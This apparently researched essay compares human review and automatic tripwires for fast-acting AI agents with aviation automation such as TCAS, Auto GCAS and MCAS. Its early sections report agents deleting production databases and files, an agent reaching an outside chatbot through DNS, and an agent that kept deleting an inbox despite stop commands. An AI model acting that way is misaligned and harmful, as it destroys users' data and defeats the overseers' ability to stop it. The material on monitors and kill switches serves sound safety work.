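# Automatic tripwires and human review for AI agents that act faster than people can check

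## The time a reviewer has before an agent's action takes effect

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. People use agents to write and run code, sort files, answer customers and buy things, and many of these actions change real systems immediately. Human review and tripwires can both catch mistaken actions. In human review, a person judges an agent's plan, action or record before, during or after the action. A tripwire automatically blocks, pauses or stops an agent when a set condition holds. A reviewer can often tell what the agent was supposed to be doing, which a simple tripwire cannot, but people are slow and some agent failures are over in seconds. Designers of uncrewed aircraft faced a similar problem earlier, and they gave the most urgent emergencies to onboard automation and kept a remote person as supervisor.

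Documented incidents show that the time available to stop an agent's action can be a matter of seconds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, including "no timely intervention", in which the failure is visible but nobody has a meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect. Their example is a coding agent in the Cursor editor that deleted a company's live production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a user's account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These are anecdotes, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the published record, not how often such failures happen. Still, someone who looked away to answer a message could have missed all of the first incident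 and much of the second.

### One cycle of an agent

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it the task and a record of everything so far. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and passes the updated record back to the model. Unless someone has built in a pause, the person who typed the request need not be involved again until the final answer arrives.

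*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed each cycle of model work and tool use in about 4,300 logged sessions from 43 developers, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median cycle, the model took 4.9 seconds and the tool took 0.1 seconds, so a typical agent acts about every five seconds. The averages are much higher, at 11.5 seconds for the model and 16.8 for the tool, because a few calls run for minutes or hours. An average request took about 11 tool calls, and one request in a hundred took 113 or more.

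The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, long enough for an agent running at the median pace to complete about 17 cycles. That wait includes reading, thinking, typing and presumably breaks, so it is a poor estimate of how fast a person reacts to an alarm.

Damage can also spread faster than cycle time suggests. A single command can empty a directory, and most of the five seconds is the time the model took to write it. Agents also run in parallel. According to company figures quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

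### The timing condition

Two quantities decide whether a response can help. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last moment at which a response can prevent the harm. The response latency is the time a person or machine needs to notice, decide and make a response take effect. Review can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < time budget.

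*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the response to a problem into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and understanding is often the slow step for a person. The paper also notes that the steps can overlap, and that a precautionary shutdown can go ahead before anyone understands what is wrong.

The last term can be long too. Pistillo and colleagues separate three lags: from the agent's activity to an automated flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. Because that was nearly nine-tenths of the elapsed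 time, a faster alarm would have changed little.

Suppose an aircraft is 30 seconds from a collision and needs 10 seconds of climbing to get clear (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). The climb has to begin within 20 seconds, so the time budget is 20 seconds. A remote supervisor who is busy with another aircraft takes 8 seconds to notice the alert and 10 more to understand the situation and choose a manoeuvre. The command then takes 3 seconds to cross the radio link and move the controls. The total is 21 seconds, one second over the budget. If the supervisor had been looking at the right screen and noticed the alert in 2 seconds, the total would have been 15 seconds and the aircraft would have avoided the collision. Onboard automation that completes the whole sequence in 2 seconds has 18 seconds to spare, regardless of where the supervisor was looking.

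Suppose an agent starts deleting database rows it should have kept, at 200 rows a second. An alert appears immediately, but the reviewer needs 90 seconds to finish with another one. Understanding the new alert takes 60 seconds, deciding to stop the agent takes 10, and the agent stops 5 seconds later. By then, 165 seconds have passed and the agent has deleted 33,000 rows. Unlike a collision, this harm builds up gradually, so the time budget depends on how much loss the owner can bear. If the owner could reconstruct 5,000 rows from other records, the budget is 25 seconds.

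Adding a second reviewer with no other duties removes the 90-second wait, cutting the latency to 75 seconds and the loss to 15,000 rows. That is still three times what the owner could tolerate. More reviewers would not reduce the loss further, because someone still has to spend a minute working out what is happening.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts this generally. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply it to teams of remote pilots who share a fleet and switch attention from one aircraft to another. The average time to deal with an event is

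W = W<sub>q</sub> + S,

where W<sub>q</sub> is the time the event waits for a free person and S is the time that person spends on it. Adding people pushes W<sub>q</sub> towards zero and leaves S where it was. (More staff might reduce S a little, if each can specialise or has fewer things to keep in mind. Better displays and training probably do more.)

Review queues are still a serious problem. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, roughly the rate Anthropic reports. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, so more reviewers are an obvious part of the remedy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and track how long requests have been waiting for approval. It also recommends giving overseers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access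 to tools or roll back its actions. A reviewer without that authority might notice a problem and decide what to do in ten seconds, but then need an hour to find someone who can act.

The right-hand side of the inequality can also change. If the database kept deleted rows recoverable for an hour, the budget in the example would grow from 25 seconds to about an hour, and even the distracted reviewer would respond in time.

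### Before, during and after the action

People often describe all human review as keeping a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the phrase has several origins. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm; in debates over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. The time a reviewer has depends on when the review happens relative to the action.

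A person can approve each action beforehand. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to it. The action does no damage while it waits, so the reviewer can take as long as the task allows. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this to code written by an untrustworthy agent, holding the code back from anything that matters until it has passed review. A slow review then delays the work but does not let unreviewed code through. This answers the objection that taking the agent down after detection may come too late because its code could already be in a product.

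However, requiring approval slows the work and can make reviewers less attentive. At 20 seconds per approval, the average request in the TraceLab data would take 3.6 minutes longer than the 4.3 minutes it takes now. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with an example in which one system sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second reviewer is tired and in the habit of clicking "approve", which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. A pause improves safety only if the reviewer uses it to check the action, and how often reviewers catch bad actions has to be measured.

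In practice, people gradually stop approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically and also interrupt their agents more often. These users watch and can intervene, but the agent does not wait for them, so they have to stop an action before it takes effect. They also have to find the event among everything else on the screen. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), domain experts followed missions with several small drones at once, and one reported, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone".

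A reviewer who notices a problem in time may still be unable to stop the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on the OpenClaw software that began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

The third position is review after the action takes effect, which is too late to prevent that action. It can still lead to repairs, a stop before the next action, or a new rule. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its reviews of selected agent transcripts almost always happen within a week. That may be quick enough to catch a slow pattern of sabotage, but it is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion.

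### Four kinds of tripwire

When no person can review an action before it takes effect, designers use automatic tripwires, such as per-action checks and monitors. A per-action check is a rule or classifier that allows or blocks a single tool call before it runs. For example, a rule might forbid any command that deletes a backup. A monitor is an automated system that tracks an agent's actions or reasoning over a run and raises an alarm or triggers a stop. It can detect patterns that no single action would reveal.

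A circuit breaker pauses activity when a running total or rate, such as spending or deletions per minute, passes a limit. In the database example, a limit of 1,000 deletions would have paused the agent after five seconds, while the reviewer was still reading the other alert. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated technique that alters a model's internal activity.) A kill switch stops an agent that is already running, and either a person or an automatic trigger can activate it.

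Tripwires also take time to respond. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, reports separate timings for detecting an incident and for containment and recovery. Detection took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containment and recovery typically took about as long as the task itself, because restoring an environment takes work.

A tripwire that acts faster than a reviewer also needs its triggers set in advance. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a kill switch with set triggers works only if someone could anticipate and specify the triggering event, which is often impossible for an agent in a novel situation. Rolling back an agent's work requires a safe state to return to, one in which people can leave the system without further harm. After an irreversible action, there may be no such state.

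It is hard to decide by speed alone which events a machine should handle without waiting for a person. A machine that acts first will sometimes be wrong, and a person who would have known better may arrive too late to help. Aviation has had to make this decision. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* covers a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft, which leaves little room for flying any of them by hand. *GURU* (2026) describes a design for larger teams in which people set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation, while each aircraft controls its own time-critical motion.

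## Which emergencies aviation gives to onboard automation

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit. Nobody on board can take over in an emergency, so its designers had to decide beforehand which problems could wait for a person on the ground. *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Boeing wrote with Wisk and other companies, describes how people and automation would divide the work in the United States from about 2028 to 2032. No such service exists yet. The plan allows one person to supervise several aircraft only if operators can prove that this is at least as safe as flying with a pilot.

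### One supervisor, three aircraft

A supervisor would look after up to three aircraft. Before take-off, the supervisor checks the flight plan and accepts responsibility for the flight. In the air, the supervisor talks to air traffic control, watches for bad weather and other hazards, and can change the route. If permission to land doesn't arrive, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft should circle, come in later or go somewhere else. The supervisor rarely has to make these decisions within seconds.

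Keeping the aircraft stable takes continual small corrections. The automation makes them alone, and the supervisor has no way to intervene.

Boeing lists six examples of emergencies: loss of the radio link to the ground, loss of the system that detects and avoids other traffic, loss of GPS, a propulsion failure, a failure in the energy storage system, and a medical emergency on board. The aircraft is mainly responsible for starting the prepared procedure, such as a diversion to another landing site. The automation notifies the supervisor, who can override it while the link works and can hand the other two aircraft under their supervision to a colleague. Medical emergencies fit this scheme less well because someone has to notice that a passenger is ill. The plan includes a help button that connects passengers to staff and can start an emergency procedure.

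If the radio link fails, the sequence is:

1. The aircraft enters a preset lost-link state and tries to reconnect.
2. Meanwhile, it continues along its planned route, following the last clearance it received from air traffic control.
3. If it cannot reconnect, its transponder automatically broadcasts the code 7400, which identifies a lost link.
4. The supervisor contacts air traffic control through another channel, verifies that the aircraft is sending the code, and confirms that it is following its lost-link procedure.
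5. The controllers start their own lost-link procedure. The managers of landing sites along the route coordinate so that the aircraft has somewhere to go if it must land early.

The supervisor cannot override the aircraft during a lost link because no command would reach it, so predictability is important. If the aircraft follows a route that everyone already has, controllers can keep other traffic away from it without knowing what its software is doing. Boeing does not treat a lost link as life-threatening in itself, but if something else fails at the same time, the aircraft must also handle that failure alone.

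Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy, told Aviation Week that the company designed the aircraft to be "not dependent on the response time of the operator". If a critical part of the propulsion or flight system fails, the aircraft starts an automatic landing without waiting for anyone. The supervisor can send it a new heading or altitude but cannot fly it by hand, even in an emergency. Lovegren argued that people are bad at going from a relaxed state to intense activity, and that expecting them to step in would add risk.

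This is plausible, but Wisk also has a commercial reason to believe it. It hopes each supervisor will eventually handle five, eight or even ten aircraft, which would be impossible if every emergency immediately needed a person's full attention.

In July 2026, Wisk and NASA tested the arrangement in a simulator over four days. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, Wisk's supervisors managed simulated flights between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area and dealt directly with air traffic controllers. Wisk gathered data on response time, delays in completing tasks, situational awareness and mental workload. A Wisk manager told the Aerospace America journalist Brinkmann that in some scenarios one supervisor faced more than one emergency at a time.

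Wisk announced that one person can safely manage three aircraft. However, neither AIN nor Brinkmann gives response times or error rates, and Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights were in the air at once. The listed measurements also cover only the people, not how reliably the onboard automation picks the right response. That reliability matters a great deal if the supervisor is not supposed to step in when it picks the wrong one. The number of aircraft per person may not be able to rise much, because in January NASA had presented findings that more than four could overwhelm one person.

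### Ninety seconds and thirty seconds

Designers of collision avoidance systems have used the time remaining to decide whether to rely on the pilot or the machine. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues describe a two-stage system for helicopters and air taxis. In the first stage, the system issues a caution about 90 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. The display marks which headings and rates of climb or descent to avoid, and the pilot chooses whether and how to manoeuvre.

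If the conflict continues, a resolution advisory follows at about 30 seconds, commanding the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre at once, for example by climbing or turning left. The system assumes a response within 5 seconds. Under the industry standard, a person always responds to the cautions, but automation may carry out the resolution advisories.

A rough calculation shows why delay is so much more dangerous in the second stage. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height with 30 seconds left, and only one manoeuvres, climbing at the 1,000 feet per minute that the system assumes. If it responds after 5 seconds, it gains about 420 feet in the remaining 25 (ignoring the time it takes to start climbing). The busy supervisor in the earlier collision example needed 21 seconds, which would leave 9 seconds of climbing and a gap of 150 feet. A gap under 100 feet can count as a near mid-air collision.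 After a caution, with 90 seconds left, the same 21-second response would still leave more than a minute. This rough comparison suggests relying on a person at 90 seconds and a machine at 30, and designers can turn it into a formal rule for choosing who responds.

In an earlier NASA study that Smith and colleagues use for comparison, remote pilots took about 18 seconds to respond to a caution. They used a mouse and keyboard and had to ask air traffic control before leaving their route. But when they received a resolution advisory with exact instructions, they responded in about 3 seconds. An attentive person on the ground can therefore meet the 5-second limit.

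Boeing nevertheless has the aircraft carry out resolution advisories without the supervisor's approval. That makes sense because the supervisor might be looking at one of the other two aircraft, or the link might be down. Once the danger has passed, either the automation or the supervisor can return the aircraft to its course.

### How airline pilots respond in practice

Large airliners already carry an older system of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). On most aircraft, the pilots carry out its resolution advisories by hand. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines how well they do this, using radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Both researchers work for EUROCONTROL, which helps manage Europe's air traffic.

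Their data covered twelve months, more than nine million flight hours and over a million occasions when two aircraft were near each other. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Of these, 144 only limited the pilot's rate of climb or descent. The radar messages did not include the limit, so the researchers could not tell whether the pilots had obeyed, and they scored only the remaining 1,032.

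The first scoring method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed TCAS ordered. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of the advisories correctly. They responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to about 5%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving opposite to the ordered direction.

Most of the pilots in that last third did not fly towards the other aircraft. About nine in ten of these cases involved an order to level off. If an aircraft is climbing fast when the order comes and is still climbing 8 seconds later, the method counts the response as "opposite", even if the pilot has already begun to slow the climb. A review of individual cases found that most of the pilots had levelled off late.

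A pilot who follows the standard procedure could still fail this test. The procedure allows 5 seconds to react, and going from level flight to the required rate of descent takes another 3.1 seconds at the standard acceleration. The aircraft would therefore reach that rate 0.1 seconds after the 8-second check.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for the pilot's reaction time, the standard acceleration and some error in the radar data. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction.

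| Response after 8 seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Too strong | 5% | 4% |

The second method gives a higher figure, 59%, for airlines alone. Cargo flights (51%), military and other flights (41%) and business flights (40%) did worse. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes 58.7% from the same research, apparently as the figure for all flight crews, but the overall result is 55%.

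The authors suspect that the first method counts too many responses as opposite, and would like to check it against recordings from the aircraft. By either method, pilots did poorly on the advisories that demand the most from them. At best, they correctly followed only about a third of orders to climb or descend. TCAS sometimes strengthens or reverses its first order because the manoeuvre isn't working. Pilots got more than half of these revised orders wrong, though there were few of them.

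Following the orders seems to help, although the evidence here comes from only a few cases. In close encounters with an order to descend, the average vertical gap between the two aircraft was 407 feet when the aircraft given the order obeyed (four cases), 295 feet when it responded too weakly (twelve cases) and 60 feet when it did the opposite (two cases).

### Why simulator pilots did better

In a NASA simulator in 2023, Smith and colleagues had twelve helicopter pilots each fly ten encounters in which they carried out the advisories themselves, and ten in which the automation did so while they watched. The pilots began their manoeuvres after 2 seconds on average, well within the 5 seconds allowed, and the automation began within 1 second.

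There were no near mid-air collisions with either manual or automatic responses. The aircraft came closer than the recommended distance in 65 of 120 encounters with manual responses and 68 of 120 with automatic ones. The automation therefore made no measurable difference to safety, and only seven of the twelve pilots preferred it.

Those high numbers of close approaches are partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had told the pilots to ignore the cautions and wait for a resolution advisory. In a third set of encounters, the pilots could act on the caution, and this extra minute helped far more than the second that automation saved at the end. They came too close in only 9 of 120 encounters, and 97 never reached a resolution advisory.

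The NASA and EUROCONTROL results are not directly comparable, because NASA timed the start of the manoeuvre and EUROCONTROL checked the vertical speed the aircraft had reached. A pilot could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. But the difference in circumstances probably matters more. The European data contain roughly one initial advisory for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might wait nine years for one. The NASA pilots had one about every five minutes, after more than two hours of training, with no other traffic and no air traffic controllers to talk to. Smith and colleagues call the NASA pilots' response times the fastest anyone could reasonably expect.

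Tests of people who review AI agents have the same difficulty, because a reviewer who knows that ten alarms are coming in the next hour will probably respond much faster than one who has seen no real alarm all year.

European pilots may also have had information that TCAS lacked. TCAS projects an aircraft's current path forward and doesn't account for a climbing aircraft being about to level off at its assigned height. A pilot who plans to level off in a few seconds may see no emergency. This is only a possible explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply.

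Pilots can also have good reason to disobey an advisory when they have information the system lacks. The NASA pilots deliberately contradicted 20 advisories, or 7.6%. In half of these cases, they thought an order to descend was taking them too close to the ground. The version of the system in the simulator had no terrain data, so it could not take the ground into account.

### Letting the autopilot respond

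On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can carry out a resolution advisory. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from Europe's air traffic research programme, used simulated encounters to estimate the effect of extending this to every aircraft with TCAS. Its main measure was the risk ratio, the risk of collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it.

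The baseline assumed that 20% of pilots ignored their advisories and the rest gave exactly the response TCAS is designed around. This gave a risk ratio of 32.3%. If every aircraft instead responded automatically after 4 seconds, the ratio fell to 12.5%. But if the pilots who had ignored advisories also opted out of the automation, it fell only to 30.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from aircraft whose pilots would otherwise have ignored the advisory, rather than from quicker or smoother manoeuvres.

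Slow automation could increase risk. With a 7-second delay and the same pilots opting out, the risk ratio rose to 38.6%. The SESAR Joint Undertaking recommended a delay of no more than 4 seconds.

These results come from a model, and the best of them assumes that nobody switches the automation off. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. The company is promoting its own product, and it does not say whether crews had good reasons for disconnecting the autopilot in the other 9%. Still, if four out of five pilots obey advisories without automation, and nine out of ten accept automation when they have it, much of the predicted benefit may be achievable.

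A quick response also lets designers delay the alarm. In another simulation, the SESAR Joint Undertaking delayed the advisories by 3 seconds and had the autopilot respond after 2 seconds instead of the usual 5. Fewer aircraft received an advisory, partly because some levelled off safely in the extra time. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft also waits until the last safe moment to act.

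TCAS has to be on to work. In 14 days of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that it was not operating on 1.4% of them. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that warns of nearby traffic but gives no resolution advisories, in most cases probably because the crew had chosen the wrong setting.

### When a controller and a machine give opposite orders

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the aircraft would have met. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

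The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

Either plan could have worked if both crews had followed it. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The controller's plan would probably have worked too, if the 757 had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The controller could not see what TCAS had ordered, and the crews had about half a minute to notice and resolve the contradiction.

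German investigators found that the rules on how pilots should use TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller tells them to do something else. This makes sense because TCAS takes account of what the other aircraft will do and reassesses the situation every second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old.

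Boeing solves part of this problem for air taxis by having the aircraft carry out the advisory automatically. However, the supervisor can still intervene and must follow instructions from air traffic control, so an operator would need to make clear that a controller's instruction to descend does not cancel an automatic climb.

It would also need to decide when a supervisor may break that rule. The NASA pilots had instructions to obey every advisory unless it endangered the aircraft, and some used that exception to avoid the ground. A supervisor watching three aircraft from an office would find that judgement much harder to make in a few seconds. Giving the collision-avoidance system terrain data, as the NASA pilots wanted, would remove the most common reason for needing that judgement.

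## What makes an automatic override safe enough to trust

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft is built around terrain data. It takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and gives control back to the pilot. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Pilots flying into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

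*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times, first as the student passed 12,500 feet. The instructor had noticed in time and knew what to do, but could not move the student's controls. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

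Waiting for the student to wake up would not have worked. A pilot who passes out this way is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). At the rate the student was falling, the jet would have lost more than 24,000 feet in those 27 seconds.

### Waiting until the last moment

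Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position and altitude, a model of how the aircraft performs, and a stored digital map of the terrain. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. It acts only when the path touches the buffer, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity (5g). It holds this manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point.

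An alarm based on the aircraft's current path, like that of TCAS, would go off constantly in a fighter, because pilots dive at the ground on purpose. Suppose a fighter is in a 45-degree dive towards flat ground at 820 feet per second (these numbers are invented). It loses 580 feet every second. If rolling level takes a second, the aircraft loses about 600 feet in the roll and another 1,500 in the 5g pull, so a recovery has to start by about 2,100 feet. At 10,000 feet the aircraft is 17 seconds from the ground, but a recovery would still work for almost 14 of those seconds, and Auto GCAS does not intervene during that time.

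To find out how late an automatic recovery should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they stopped feeling comfortable. The designers decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the example, the system should start its recovery between about 3,000 and 2,100 feet, which leaves no time to ask anyone for approval.

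This delay makes the trigger more accurate. Many pilots heading for the ground 14 seconds before the last possible moment to recover are attacking a target. A pilot who has still done nothing with one second left is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. But a late recovery leaves little room for an error in the map or the aircraft model, so the designers added the buffer.

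The recovery manoeuvre is always the same. A manoeuvre calculated for each situation might need less height, but engineers can test a single fixed manoeuvre much more thoroughly, and the onboard computer can predict it quickly. It also matches how pilots train to recover, and Hobbs and colleagues say this familiarity gave pilots a very positive view of the system.

### Why preventing collisions came third

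The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to getting pilots to accept the system, even though it puts preventing collisions last.

To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS stays off when the aircraft is refuelling in the air or flying too slowly to pull up safely, and when any subsystem Auto GCAS depends on has failed. It also stays off during landings to avoid interfering. Pilots can also switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. These exceptions can all cause misses. For example, a disoriented pilot who is flying too slowly gets a notice about the low speed but no automatic recovery.

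The designers accepted those misses because false alarms could have done much more harm. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" (an automatic recovery with no collision coming) would probably make pilots turn the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. Fighter pilots who doubt Auto GCAS can turn it off, much as airline pilots who doubt a TCAS advisory can choose not to follow it.

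The Marine Corps considered the same concern when it tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. The Aviationist reports that it used 16 of the 64 test flights specifically to check for false warnings and recoveries over flat desert and mountains.

### What the tests and saves show

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that by autumn 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory had made 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. If those tests were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2%. But the testers chose the situations, and successful fly-ups do not show how often the system would activate when it shouldn't. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports a lower success rate for actual use, where the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground.

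Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, he found that the accident data left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate how often these crashes happened. After he added the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all. His findings helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system.

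As of 2022, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. The company, which helped develop the system, counts only one of the three F-22 cases as a save, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the other two, the pilot heard the warning and pulled up without automatic help.

Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have been too late on their own (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). Even if a few cases are doubtful, the total is high compared with the Air Force's forecast. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over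 the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, and the system passed that number within a few years.

The Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on newer carrier aircraft too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a system's safety while it operates and intervenes when necessary. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), summarising work by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

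| Part | What it does | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the job; may be too complex to prove safe | The pilot |
| Monitor | Checks whether the system is about to cross a defined boundary | Comparison of the recovery path with the terrain |
| Backup controller | Takes a simple action that restores safety | Roll level and pull up |
| Switch | Determines which controller is in command | Logic that takes and returns control |

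The primary controller could also be a neural network, or software whose code only the manufacturer has seen. Engineers verify the other three parts, which are much simpler, and do not have to repeat that work whenever someone updates the primary controller.

The guarantee depends on the switching point. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch while the backup can still reach safety. For a car, this means that

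vt + v²/2a ≤ d,

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, a is how hard they slow the car, and d is the distance to the wall. At 28 metres per second (63 miles per hour), with brakes that remove 8 metres per second of speed every second, the car needs 49 metres to stop. If the monitor brakes at 50 metres but the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels 14 metres first and hits the wall at about 32 miles per hour.

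Hobbs and colleagues also describe a way to satisfy this condition at every step. Before passing on a command from the primary controller, the filter predicts where that command would take the system, then simulates the backup from there. If the backup would keep the system within its limits and bring it to a safe state, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over from the system's current position, which the filter checked one step earlier to confirm that the backup could reach safety from there. As long as the system starts somewhere safe and the model is accurate, the backup can always bring it to a safe state.

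A safe state for a car can be a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe state might be to circle well above the terrain.

The model can also become wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If damage limited an F-16 to a 3g pull, the jet could not follow a recovery path that assumed 5g, and Auto GCAS would act too late.

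The standard for run-time assurance in aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and an "input manager" for incoming data. It is meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. Manufacturers can use it to justify complex functions that they could not certify by traditional methods, but the safety components themselves must still meet the level of assurance set by the aircraft's safety assessment.

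Run-time assurance adds parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be good enough. A faulty override is especially dangerous because it can act against a pilot who is flying correctly.

### Two aircraft that responded to false data

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when that angle became too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software used only one on each flight.

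On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it with switches on the control column. MCAS could activate again five seconds after he released the switches. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

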